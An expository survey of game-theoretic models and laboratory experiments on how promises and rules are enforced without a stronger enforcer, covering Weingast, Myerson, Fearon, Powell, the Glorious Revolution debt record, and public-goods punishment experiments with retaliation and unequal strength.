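Weingast's game includes a ruler whom citizens can keep or remove. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast object that accounts of the rule of law tend to assume either a strong enforcer or people with a taste for obeying the law. Their 2012 model assumes neither. A seller deals regularly with two buyers and sometimes has a chance to save money by cheating one of them. There is no ruler, court or police force, and the buyers can punish the seller only by not buying.

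Suppose a seller has two buyers, the price is 10, and the seller's cost is 6 per sale. The seller values profit next period at 0.9 of the same profit now. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only that buyer stays away next period, the seller loses profit worth 3.6 now, so cheating is worthwhile. If both buyers stay away, the loss is 7.2, which is more than the seller saves by cheating.

The buyers have private and differing ideas of what counts as cheating, so neither can tell when the other has a real grievance, and the seller cannot predict what will provoke a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast therefore added to their model an institution, such as a village's elders or a merchant guild, that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It has no power to enforce its rulings, but everyone can work out how it would rule.

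The other difficulty is that an uninjured buyer who joins a boycott gives up the benefit of a purchase. The buyer still joins because refusing would show that it no longer finds the common classification worth supporting. The other buyer would then give up on boycotts, and the seller could cheat both. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if the institution recognises enough of the wrongs that the buyer cares about. Hadfield and Weingast infer that the classification has to be general, public, stable and open to new complaints, features that philosophers associate with the rule of law. A review by the International Center for Law & Economics, *What Is Law?*, describes the model as an existence proof rather than an empirical prediction. The model is also fragile, because a single buyer's defection ends all deterrence.

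In a larger market, traders have the further problem of finding out who has cheated. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) offers a solution based on the law merchant, the commercial law of medieval Europe. Its example is the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant towns met and might never deal with each other again. In the model, a trader pays a judge a small fee before each deal to ask whether the other party has any unpaid judgments on record. If the other party then cheats, the trader can complain to the judge, at some cost, and the judge may award damages. The judge cannot make the cheat pay, but he can record the unpaid judgment, and honest traders will then refuse to deal with the cheat.

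Each step has to be worthwhile for the person who takes it. Traders ask about their partners partly because the judge hears complaints only from those who asked. Victims complain if they expect the damages to exceed the cost of complaining. Ignoring discounting, a cheat who owes 20 and earns 6 at each fair should pay if he plans to attend at least four more. If he is about to retire, he has no reason to pay. Almendares (2025) points out in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* that official sanctions did not extend far in this world, and a cheat could leave town. The judge's records solve that problem only for people who want to keep trading.

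Economic historians have strongly criticised the example. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), the fairs had no private judges, and a dedicated public court operated throughout each one. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) find no support in economic history for the wider belief that private arrangements successfully replaced public enforcement. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the story a myth and argues that medieval merchants had little need for a specialised law. Leeson and Smith (2011), in *The Law Merchant and International Trade*, argue instead that international merchants set up their own courts because the authorities did not enforce private contracts. Even if they are right about other places, merchants in Champagne could take their disputes to a public court. The model's logic still holds, but its best-known case does not show that records and boycotts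 work without force behind them.

### Communities and specialised enforcers

A group that can pay enforcers has to decide how much to rely on them rather than on its members' refusal to cooperate with violators. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018) compared these methods in *Sustaining Cooperation*. In the simplest version of their model, each member of a small group decides every period how much to sacrifice for something that benefits all the others. Without enforcers, the members can threaten to stop contributing for good if anyone shirks. Alternatively, they can excuse one member from production and have that member punish shirkers. Punishing also requires a sacrifice from the enforcer, who does it only because the producers would stop cooperating if a shirker escaped punishment.

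With k producers, a discount factor of δ and a contribution of x that gives each other member f(x), the highest contribution that k + 1 producers can sustain without an enforcer satisfies

x = δ × k × f(x)

If one of the k + 1 becomes an enforcer, who can spend y to inflict a loss of g(y), the conditions for relying on punishment alone are

x = g(y) and y = δ / (1 − δ) × k × f(x)

The enforcer takes a loss once to punish a shirker and then benefits from cooperation in every later period, so a modest reward can support a heavy punishment.

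The result depends on punishment effectiveness, which is the target's loss per unit the punisher spends. The table applies the model to an invented group of 13, with f(x) = √x and δ = 0.25. In the last column, each offence is followed by a period when the shirker makes amends and the others contribute nothing.

| Punishment effectiveness | Contribution with no enforcer | With an enforcer alone | With an enforcer and withheld cooperation |
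|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 36 | 21.4 |

When enforcers' effectiveness is above 1, punishing a shirker by withholding cooperation as well as through an enforcer makes things worse. It hurts the shirker, but it also hurts the enforcer, who depends on the same cooperation and so becomes less willing to punish. When effectiveness is below 1, the extra pressure on the shirker outweighs the loss of enforcement. If enforcers are ineffective enough, the group does better with no enforcers and everyone producing. Patience and larger groups favour having an enforcer.

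Acemoglu and Wolitzky count the risk enforcers take in investigating, pursuing and catching people as part of the cost of punishment. Punishment is therefore less effective against a violator who can fight back. In the table, if resistance doubles the enforcer's costs, effectiveness falls from 1 to 0.5. The sustainable contribution then falls from 16 to 4 if the group relies on the enforcer alone, but only to 11.4 if it also withholds cooperation. This suggests that groups facing strong violators should rely more on withholding cooperation, although the model leaves out the possibility that the enforcer loses.

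These figures leave out a weakness of community enforcement. If a group responds to any offence by ending cooperation, a single mistake can make cooperation collapse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite accounts of Somalia in which small transgressions set off feuds and even tribal wars. With a specialised enforcer, cooperation breaks down only if a producer errs and the enforcer then errs in responding. If each errs 1 per cent of the time, cooperation breaks down about once in 10,000 occasions instead of once in 100.

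### Who guards the enforcers

Enforcers also need a reason to do their job, and inspectors placed over them would need inspectors of their own. The economist Leonid Hurwicz addressed this problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?" In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the producers whom the enforcers police can punish the enforcers by ceasing to cooperate, so no further inspectors are needed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also suggest a version with several ranks of enforcers, in which each rank punishes the one below and the public disciplines the top rank. Society then does not fall apart when one constable neglects his duty, because his superiors can punish him.

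A ruler at the top of such a hierarchy has to worry about the people who put him there. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a leader who, to rule an island, must defeat the current ruler and then every later challenger. His chance of winning follows Tullock's formula, where each side's resources are its number of captains. Captains fight only if they expect a share of the island's revenue, but once the leader has won, he does not need them until the next challenge. He does not need soldiers to make the islanders obey, because they need somebody to decide who may harvest which field, and a peasant does better to give way than to fight a rival who has the ruler's permission. The leader is therefore tempted to keep the captains' share, and captains who foresee this will not fight for him.

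In Myerson's example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. If the leader deals with every captain separately, so that none learns how he treats the rest, he cannot credibly recruit anyone against rivals with more than 12 captains. If the captains meet at a court, and would all desert him at the next challenge after he cheated one of them, the limit rises to 16. If their loss of confidence would bring him down at once, the limit is 38. In equilibrium, each side then has 30 captains, who together receive 83 per cent of the revenue.

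The threat of desertion is too weak because it would hurt the ruler only when the next challenger arrived. Until then, he could cheat all his captains and keep the whole revenue, which is worth 360 to him, while continuing to pay 30 captains is worth only 100. He keeps his word only if he would lose his position immediately by cheating. A leader who wants followers therefore gains by giving them the means to overthrow him, because their combined strength makes his promises credible.

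Some rulers have escaped this constraint. Myerson mentions Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who spread so much suspicion among their courtiers that nobody could organise against them. He regards such cases as exceptions, because people who had foreseen the tyranny would not have helped the tyrant to power.

### Organised violators and unneeded enforcers

All these models assume that the enforcers can coordinate better than the people they punish, which may not be true. Hadfield and Weingast's seller faces the two buyers alone. If other sellers reimbursed it for 2 of the 7.2 it would lose in a boycott, cheating would be profitable again. In the speeding example, if a majority of drivers agreed to speed together, they would make speeding safe for one another. Announcing a clear limit on a ruler may not help those who want to defend it either, because the ruler's allies can also read the constitution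 and prepare for him to break it.

The mechanism also weakens when the strong stop needing the people who restrain them. A boycott does not hurt a seller who can live without the buyers, and producers cannot discipline enforcers who no longer depend on what they produce. Myerson's model allows a rough calculation for a ruler whose captains can only desert him. The largest share of revenue that he can credibly promise them is

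p × λ / (δ + λ)

where p is his chance of winning a battle, λ is the yearly rate of challenges and δ is now the rate at which he discounts the future, 5 per cent in the example. For an even battle, the share is at most 40 per cent if a challenger comes every five years, 14 per cent if one comes every 50 years, and 2 per cent if one comes every 500.

People outside the court have even less protection. Myerson writes that if the courtiers regard some group as alien, the ruler can cheat its members without losing anyone's trust, which leaves them much like Hume's powerless creatures. He adds that, from ancient Greece to modern Europe, states have often extended political rights because they needed larger armies and had to earn the soldiers' loyalty. A ruler who could win wars without those soldiers would not have had that reason to share power.

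## Models of promises between parties of similar or shifting strength

Myerson's leader keeps his word because his captains can act together against him. Two parties with no allies or courts can also keep their promises if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose two equally strong states agree to fish only on their own side of a lake. Each earns 6 a year if both comply. A state that poaches while the other complies earns 10, and the other earns nothing. If both poach, they deplete the stock and earn 2 each. In any one year, each state earns more by poaching, whatever the other does.

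Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They write T for the temptation to cheat a partner who complies (10), R for the reward when both comply (6), P for the punishment when both cheat (2) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). The discount factor d is the present value of 1 received next year, so a patient state has a d close to 1. Suppose that each state complies until the other poaches, and then poaches for good. Complying is worth R/(1 − d) in total. Poaching is worth T this year and P in every later year, or T + dP/(1 − d). The agreement is therefore self-enforcing if

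d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the example, the agreement holds only if d is at least 4/8, or 0.5. If d is 0.9, complying is worth 60 and poaching is worth 28. If d is 0.4, complying is worth 10 and poaching is worth 11.3, so the agreement fails.

The discount factor d must also include the chance that the dealings will continue. If a state values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's but sees only an even chance that any fish will be left, its effective d is 0.45 and it poaches. If both states know which year will be the last, each will poach in that year. Neither then has anything to lose by poaching the year before, and by the same reasoning both poach from the first year.

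Strength affects the condition through P, the violator's payoff once its victim retaliates. If one state has the better navy and would earn 5 a year in a fishing war, it will keep the agreement only if its d is at least 0.8. If it would earn 6 or more, no amount of patience is enough, and its neighbour is in the position of Hume's powerless creatures. An agreement can hold between unequal sides, but only if the weaker one can make a breach unprofitable for the stronger.

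### Breaches that nobody can punish

The condition assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. A long future doesn't help, because the victim of a successful ambush is dead and cannot punish it.

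Suppose one of the fishing states could conquer the other and then earn 10 every year, instead of 10 once and 2 thereafter. Since complying earns only 6 a year, it would attack however patient it was. Patience can even make an attack more likely. If the attacker earns nothing in the year of the conquest and 10 a year afterwards, it attacks only if its d is above 0.6.

Fearon worked out how large an advantage from striking first two states can tolerate. Let pf be a state's chance of winning if it attacks, ps its chance if the other side attacks first, and cA and cB the two sides' costs of war, as shares of what they are dividing. A division that neither side wants to overturn exists only if

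pf − ps ≤ cA + cB

Take two equal states that would each lose 0.15 in a war. If the attacker wins 60 per cent of the time, the difference on the left is 0.2, and any split that gives each side between 45 and 55 per cent will hold. If the attacker wins 70 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.4 and no split will hold, even though the states are still equal.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have believed that these advantages were very large, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that such advantages leave fewer acceptable deals, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

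### When one side expects to grow stronger

A promise can also fail because the balance of power is about to change. Suppose two sides divide a pie worth 1 in every period, and the winner of a war would keep the whole pie from then on. The declining side would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 later, and fighting would reduce its payoff by c. Its expected payoff from war now is p1/(1 − d) − c, where d is the discount factor.

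If it waits, the most it can get in this period is the whole pie. From the next period on, the rising side will offer only enough to keep it from fighting, which is what a war would be worth to it by then. The declining side therefore attacks now if

p1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × [p2/(1 − d) − c]

With d at 0.9, p1 at 0.9 and c at 2, war now is worth 7 to the declining side and waiting is worth 9 × p2 − 0.8, so it attacks if p2 is below about 0.87. It would go to war to avoid a fall of little more than three percentage points, even though both sides would be better off with a lasting division that reflected its present strength. The rising side would gladly promise such a division but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

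In Fearon's model of preventive war, each side knows the other's strength and motives, so war does not result from a misunderstanding. The declining side goes to war because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

These figures assume that the rising side sets the terms after the shift and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that, whoever sets the terms, war is certain if the shift in power within one period exceeds the surplus that peace would preserve. The table compares the two cases, with d at 0.9 and a war cost of 2 for each side.

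| Declining side's chance of winning now | Attacks if its later chance is below (rising side sets terms) | Attacks if its later chance is below (declining side sets terms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | Never |

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the rising side sets the terms. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in one period, the result is war. If it instead falls by 0.03 in each of twenty periods, it ends at 0.3 and the declining side never has a reason to attack, though the rising side has to give it 97 per cent of the pie in the first period and less in each later one. Being near parity is not especially dangerous in this model. A side with even chances tolerates a sudden fall of almost eight percentage points, more than twice what a side with a 90 per cent chance of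 winning will accept, because it has less to gain from fighting now.

The rising side can sometimes prevent the war. Powell mentions in his later survey that it could borrow or obtain foreign aid to pay more now than the present pie allows. Fearon suggests that it could also give away some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way, since states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

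Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon was more cautious, concluding that in 1914 the preventive motive made German leaders more willing to risk a war but did not cause it alone. They feared the growth of Russian military power, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

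In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell acknowledged that the model seems to require implausibly large shifts in power, and that states can offset some shocks by spending more on arms. The strongest statistical support he could cite came from American state politics, where, for example, Democratic legislators were more likely to impose procedural rules on agencies when they expected to lose control soon. Powell pointed out that a few seats can transfer a great deal of power in a legislature, but that it is much less clear what would cause such a sudden shift where institutions are weak. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the rivals of a state that is about to develop superintelligent AI. The same difficulty would arise in contracts between people and an AI system that was quickly overtaking them.

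### Enforcers too strong to bind themselves

An enforcer that stays far stronger than its subjects always has this problem. A government that can make any debtor pay can also take the creditor's money, and nobody can stop it. If its subjects foresee this, they will hide their wealth or not produce any, and the government will collect less tax than if it could make a binding promise not to seize what they have.

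According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain without cost and enforce their bargains will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. If the theorem applied to politics, a dictator would guarantee his subjects' property in return for part of what they produced. Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that such deals fail because no outside agency can force the powerful to keep their side. A laboratory experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the general point. Participants achieved better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them meant redistributing political power.

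Aldashev and Zanarone (2014), in *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions*, modelled the state as a self-enforcing agreement over the use of force. A ruler enforces contracts between two other parties. If he fails to enforce them or uses his power to expropriate, everyone produces little from then on. In an invented example, a ruler collects 20 a year in taxes, has a discount factor of 0.8, and would collect only 5 a year after a breach. Keeping his word is worth 100 to him. Breaking it is worth whatever his forces can seize plus 20 in later taxes, so he is trustworthy if they can seize 70, for a total of 90, but not if they can seize 90, for a total of 110.

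A weak ruler is tempted instead to neglect enforcement. In the version of the model that Aldashev and Zanarone published in 2017, a ruler who gains power becomes less tempted to shirk and more tempted to expropriate. They also found that faster courts favour economic development in developing countries that constrain the executive, and harm it in those that do not. The pattern fits the model, although the two groups of countries may differ in other ways. If the model is right, an enforcer should have enough power to overcome people who break contracts, but not enough to expropriate those who comply.

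### England after 1688

North and Weingast (1989) argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* that England came close to this arrangement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament's supporters removed James II and gave the crown to William and Mary. The early Stuart kings had been bad debtors. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628.

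A king who expects to borrow again has some reason to repay, but North and Weingast noted that this reason weakens when he is fighting for survival. Suppose a king owes 10 and access to credit is worth 2 a year to him. If his discount factor d is 0.9, his credit is worth 18, so he repays. If a war gives him a one-in-four chance of losing his throne each year, his effective d falls to 0.675. His credit is then worth only about 4, so he defaults.

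After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of loans, and Parliament represented the wealthy. The king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. North and Weingast argued that the Crown accepted these limits because Parliament provided enough revenue to remove much of the temptation to default, and because the dethroning of Charles I and James II made the threat to remove another king credible. They also thought that the uprising against Charles would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. On their account, the Crown's promises became believable partly because it was not far stronger than the subjects it owed money to.

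As evidence, North and Weingast pointed to the market for government debt. The debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent at the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent by the 1730s. North and Weingast inferred that lenders saw less risk, since they were lending much more at lower rates.

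Sussman and Yafeh dispute this in a paper whose main title is also *Constitutions and Commitment*. They found that the risk premium on British debt, the extra interest lenders charge for the chance of losing their money, stayed high and even rose in the decades after the Revolution. Interest rates also continued to fluctuate with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century. These findings weaken the argument from interest rates more than the argument from the amount borrowed, because lenders may have trusted the new government enough to lend it far more while still considering the loans risky.

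Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, modelled an economy divided between owners of land and owners of capital. He argued that giving several bodies a veto makes promises more credible only under some patterns of partisan interest. If landowners paid the taxes that serviced the debt and also controlled every body with a veto, those bodies could all agree to default. Requiring Parliament's consent therefore protected lenders only as long as they had allies there.

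### Hostages and collateral

Parties who cannot find a constrained enforcer can sometimes change the consequences of a breach themselves. Rulers used to exchange relatives as hostages, and the economist Thomas Schelling discussed this practice in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Oliver Williamson extended the idea to commerce in a 1983 article on using hostages to support exchange. If the two fishing states dealt with each other for only one year, each could gain at most 4 by poaching. A state that had deposited something it valued at 5 would therefore comply if it expected to lose the deposit for poaching.

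A good hostage is something that the giver values, that the holder can keep or destroy after a breach, and that the holder does not want to keep when there has been no breach. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the one her captor would be less tempted to keep. Cash fails the last condition because the holder gains by falsely accusing the giver of a breach and keeping the money.

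In Stuart England, merchants stored bullion in the Tower of London for safety until the government, which was guarding it, seized £130,000 in 1640 and bankrupted many of them. The Crown also secured some of its forced loans on royal lands, including one of £60,000 in 1625, but still did not repay them until 1628. Collateral is of little use to a lender who cannot take it from a defaulting king, so it works best when the person who would lose by a breach already holds it. A fortress or a fleet is dangerous to pledge because handing it over changes the balance of power.

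### Splitting an exchange into small steps

Schelling also suggested dividing a one-time deal into a series of smaller ones. Suppose two sides want to swap goods, and each values what it gives up at 60 and what it receives at 100. If A delivers everything first, B can save 60 by delivering nothing. If they swap in twenty instalments, B can save only 3 by cheating on one, and it gives up a profit of 2 on every later instalment.

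B can still gain by cheating on the last instalment, because it has no later profit to lose. If A expects this, A will withhold its own last delivery. That gives B a reason to cheat in the round before, and the exchange can unravel back to the first round. To prevent this, B must stand to lose something else worth at least 3, such as A's business next year, rather than the 60 it would need to have at stake without instalments.

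The method fails if the parties cannot divide the goods, or if a single step determines who is stronger. A rebel army that surrenders its weapons in ten batches may still be able to defend itself after the fourth batch but not after the fifth, which is one reason civil-war settlements are hard to carry out. Land can pose the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary to defend Leningrad. Fearon attributes the refusal partly to the Finns' belief that he would use the islands to press for more.

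Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that also gives military strength. Each concession weakens the state that makes it and leads to another demand, but the two never fight as long as small pieces of land bring small changes in strength. Fighting can break out when a single piece, such as a mountain pass, makes the balance of strength jump. Powell calculated that if war always destroys a fixed share of the benefits, say 20 per cent, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Small steps can therefore keep the peace, but the state that keeps conceding may end up with much less than it had.

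### Monitoring

Retaliation deters cheating only if the victim finds out in time. If a violator can cheat for L years before the other side responds, the condition for a self-enforcing agreement becomes

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With d at 0.9, the fishing agreement survives a delay of six years but not seven. The inspectors have to notice preparations for a decisive breach while the victim can still respond. Parliament's new right to audit spending after 1688 was useful because Parliament could also refuse the next request for money.

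Inspections may reveal information that the inspected party needs to keep secret. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Japan's chief of staff estimated about a 50 percent chance of victory if the attack began immediately, while Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to fight. Fearon argues that Japan might have obtained concessions by proving its strength, but that explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan. Armies that rely on secrecy or surprise have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

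Information about breaches is also useless to a side that has become too weak to act on it. Fearon considers a hypothetical Russian promise, made before 1914, not to exploit Russia's growing strength in the Balkans. Even if Austria could have observed every breach, it would have had to accept a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy, because Russia would by then have been stronger.

### Giving each side the power to hurt the other

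Rivals can also make their promises believable by leaving themselves open to retaliation, much as Myerson's leader did with his captains. In the earlier example of two equal states, no peaceful split would hold if an attacker won 70 per cent of the time and a war cost each side 0.15. If each can raise the other's cost to 0.25, splits between 45 and 55 per cent become stable again.

Deterrence by threat of retaliation requires weapons that can survive a surprise attack, since vulnerable ones give both sides more reason to strike first. The threat must also be credible, which is difficult when retaliation may bring more destruction without recovering anything the victim has lost.

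Mutual vulnerability is less effective at preventing war when power is shifting. If the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.8, and the rising side will set the terms, the declining side's losses from fighting would have to rise from 2 to 8 to keep it from attacking. Larger losses make war less attractive now, but they also mean the declining side will have to accept worse terms later, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

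Keeping these weapons ready also costs money. Powell points out that states may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose two equal states each receive half of the pie and spend 0.15 on arms in every period. With d at 0.9, peace is worth 3.5 to each of them. If the winner of a war could disarm, a war that gave each state an even chance of winning the whole pie would be worth 5 minus the cost of fighting. Both states would then prefer war to armed peace if fighting cost each of them less than 1.5, even if neither had broken the peace.

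## Laboratory experiments on punishment between equals and unequals

In the models so far, people punish a breach only if they expect to gain by punishing. Experimenters can test this by giving volunteers money and letting them spend some of it to reduce one another's earnings. They can also control things that are hard to measure outside a laboratory, such as how much harm each person can do and whether the person harmed can retaliate.

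### The public-goods game

Most of these experiments use the public-goods game, in which a group does best if all its members contribute to a common account, but each member does better by keeping their own money. *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, working paper 2005, journal article 2008) uses a typical version. Each of four players receives 20 units of experimental money and decides how many to contribute. Every player then receives 0.4 units for each unit in the account, so a contributed unit returns 0.4 to the person who gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole.

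Each player ends up with 32 if all four contribute everything, and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider earns 44 and the others get 24 each.

In the second stage, players see what each of the others contributed and can buy punishment points. Each point costs one unit, so the loss it inflicts equals the punishment effectiveness. Nikiforakis and Normann compared groups that had an effectiveness of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with groups that could not punish. They recruited 120 people, 24 for each of the five conditions, and kept them in the same groups of four for ten periods.

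The less effective punishment is, the more the others must spend to discipline a free rider. A player who contributes nothing when everyone else contributes everything gains 12. At an effectiveness of 4, the other three can cancel this gain by buying one punishment point each, which leaves each of them with 23. At an effectiveness of 1, they have to buy four points each, which leaves each with 20, the same as if nobody had contributed.

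Of the 96 players who could punish, 81 did so at least once, and the results depended heavily on how effective punishment was. If players had cared only about money, effectiveness would have made no difference, because nobody would have punished in the last period and cooperation would have unraveled from there, as it did between the two fishing states.

| Punishment effectiveness | Average contribution (of 20) | Average contribution, periods 6–10 | Gave everything in the last two periods | Gave nothing in the last two periods | Average earnings per period |
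|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2% | 79% | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 15% | 40% | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 35% | 23% | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 52% | 2% | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 75% | 6% | 28.1 |

Contributions in the first period were similar under all five rules. They then fell in the groups without punishment and in those with an effectiveness of 1, stayed roughly level at 2, and rose only at 3 and 4. At an effectiveness of 1, groups spent more on punishment than they gained from the extra cooperation. Only the groups at 3 and 4 earned significantly more than groups that could not punish.

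Players also spent less on punishment when it was stronger. Over the ten periods, they bought 300 punishment points at an effectiveness of 1 but only 102 at an effectiveness of 4, because they had fewer free riders to punish. This fits Kleiman's argument that a credible enforcer needs to punish less often.

Some players carried out threats even though they had no financial reason to. In the final period, nine of the 24 players at an effectiveness of 4 and two of the 24 at an effectiveness of 1 punished somebody. A free rider therefore had reason to worry about people who would punish him at a loss. The deterrence models can account for such people if b, the enforcer's benefit from punishing, includes the satisfaction of doing it.

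Each rule was tested on only six groups, and groups under the same rule could behave very differently. At an effectiveness of 2, one group contributed an average of 19 units and another about 5. This would be expected if the game has several stable outcomes, as in the focal-point theories, but the two groups may simply have contained different sorts of people.

Under every rule, all members of a group had the same punishment effectiveness, so changing it altered how much harm they could do to one another but not their relative strength. Punishment also never failed, whereas an enforcer about as strong as its target may lose the fight. A free rider faced three possible punishers and did not learn which one had acted. Nikiforakis and Normann gave players new identifying numbers in every period, so nobody could retaliate.

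### When the punished can hit back

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let punished players punish back. He concluded that people who cooperate are less willing to punish free riders who can retaliate. Cooperation then breaks down, and groups earn less than they would if nobody could punish.

An earlier working paper, Nikiforakis (2004), *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, describes the procedure. The first two stages followed Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's 2000 experiment. Each punishment point took away 10 per cent of the target's first-stage income, and points became more expensive the more a player bought. Nikiforakis added a third stage, in which players learned who had punished them and could punish them in return at the same prices. Some participants stayed with the same partners for ten periods, while others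 changed groups each period.

Players who kept the same partners retaliated against 30 per cent of punishments, usually buying at least as many punishment points as they had received. Average contributions were 3.5 units without punishment and 8.4 when players could both punish and retaliate. In a small control session where players could punish but not retaliate, the average was 14.8. When players could retaliate, contributions began at around 12 and fell to about 3 by the final period, when more than half the players gave nothing.

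The results for people who changed groups are harder to interpret. When Nikiforakis introduced punishment with retaliation, contributions rose in two sessions and fell in the third. He reported an overall increase of 5 per cent, but his averages for the three sessions imply about 40 per cent. That is not far below the 51 per cent increase in his control session without retaliation, though contributions there were about twice as high. The evidence that retaliation undermines punishment is therefore stronger for people who kept the same partners.

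Retaliation weakened enforcement in two ways. First, players punished less often than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, although there was more free riding to punish. Second, punishment changed fewer people's behaviour. With fixed partners, 89 per cent of punished players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment went on to contribute more, compared with 30 per cent in Nikiforakis's. Even players who did not retaliate often kept their contributions low. Nikiforakis suggested that they saw that cooperators were reluctant to punish and expected cooperation to collapse. One participant spent most of his money on 77 punishment points without getting his group to contribute more, and had lowered his own contribution by the end.

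A rough calculation shows how much damage even occasional retaliation can do. Suppose that a point costs 1 and inflicts a loss of 4, and that one target in four hits back with a single point. The punisher then loses an average of 2 for each point, counting the price and the retaliation, so the target's loss per unit of the punisher's loss falls from 4 to 2. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, an effectiveness of 2 was too low to make contributions rise. (The two experiments priced punishment differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

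Nikiforakis thought his results might understate the problem, because free riders in the real world are often stronger than the people they exploit. He concluded that people may need a formal, independent body to enforce cooperation. Hobbes proposed the same remedy, but Nikiforakis's experiment did not test it.

### Feuds and longer games

Ten periods may be too few to judge punishment fairly, because it lowers a group's earnings early and the benefits come later. Gächter, Renner and Sefton found in 2008 that punishment raised earnings in a game of 50 periods, but their players could not retaliate. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports a game of 30 periods with 120 students in Melbourne, in which each unit spent on punishment reduced the target's earnings by 3 units. One third of the groups could not punish, and one third could punish once per period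 without being identified. In the remaining groups, players kept the same identifying number, saw who had punished whom, and could keep punishing, round after round, until everyone stopped or ran out of money.

| Rule | Average contribution | Average earnings, periods 1–15 | Average earnings, periods 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous round of punishment | 13.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
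| Unlimited open punishment | 12.6 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Retaliation did not ruin cooperation this time, and contributions were almost as high with unlimited punishment as with a single anonymous round. But some players started feuds, so spending on punishment did not decline over time, and it used up most of what the group gained by cooperating. In the second half of the game, groups with unlimited punishment did not earn significantly more than groups without punishment. The difference between the two kinds of punishment was not statistically significant either, because ten groups per rule are too few to measure effects of this size precisely.

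*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* also reports that cooperation persisted despite retaliation when players kept the same identifying numbers. Contributions and earnings were higher whenever players could communicate, whether or not they could counter-punish.

Fixed identities may explain why these results differ from those of Nikiforakis, who gave players new numbers in every period. In his experiment, a free rider could retaliate against a punisher, and in the next period nobody would know who had done it. With fixed numbers, the group can remember who retaliated and punish him later. Retaliating is therefore riskier, so the threat of it deters punishers less. If this explanation is right, near-equals can enforce a rule against someone who fights back as long as they can also identify and punish the retaliation, but they may spend so much on it that they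 are no better off.

### One strong member in a group

In all the experiments above, every member of a group could do the same amount of harm. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, compared four arrangements in which one member of a group could punish more effectively than the other three with two in which all the members were equal.

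Nikiforakis and colleagues saw reasons why a strong member might help or hurt cooperation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued that a few very powerful actors can establish a pattern of behaviour by themselves. They added that a strong member might stop everyone from leaving the punishment to somebody else, since it would be obvious who should do it. But a strong member would have less to fear from the others and might free ride, and the others might then do the same. Cooperation would also depend on whether that one member cared to enforce it.

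An invented example shows the trade-off. In a group of four equals with an effectiveness of 3, a free rider who receives one point from each of the others loses 9. If one member instead has an effectiveness of 6 and the others have 2, the average is still 3, but a weak free rider loses 10 and a strong one only 6.

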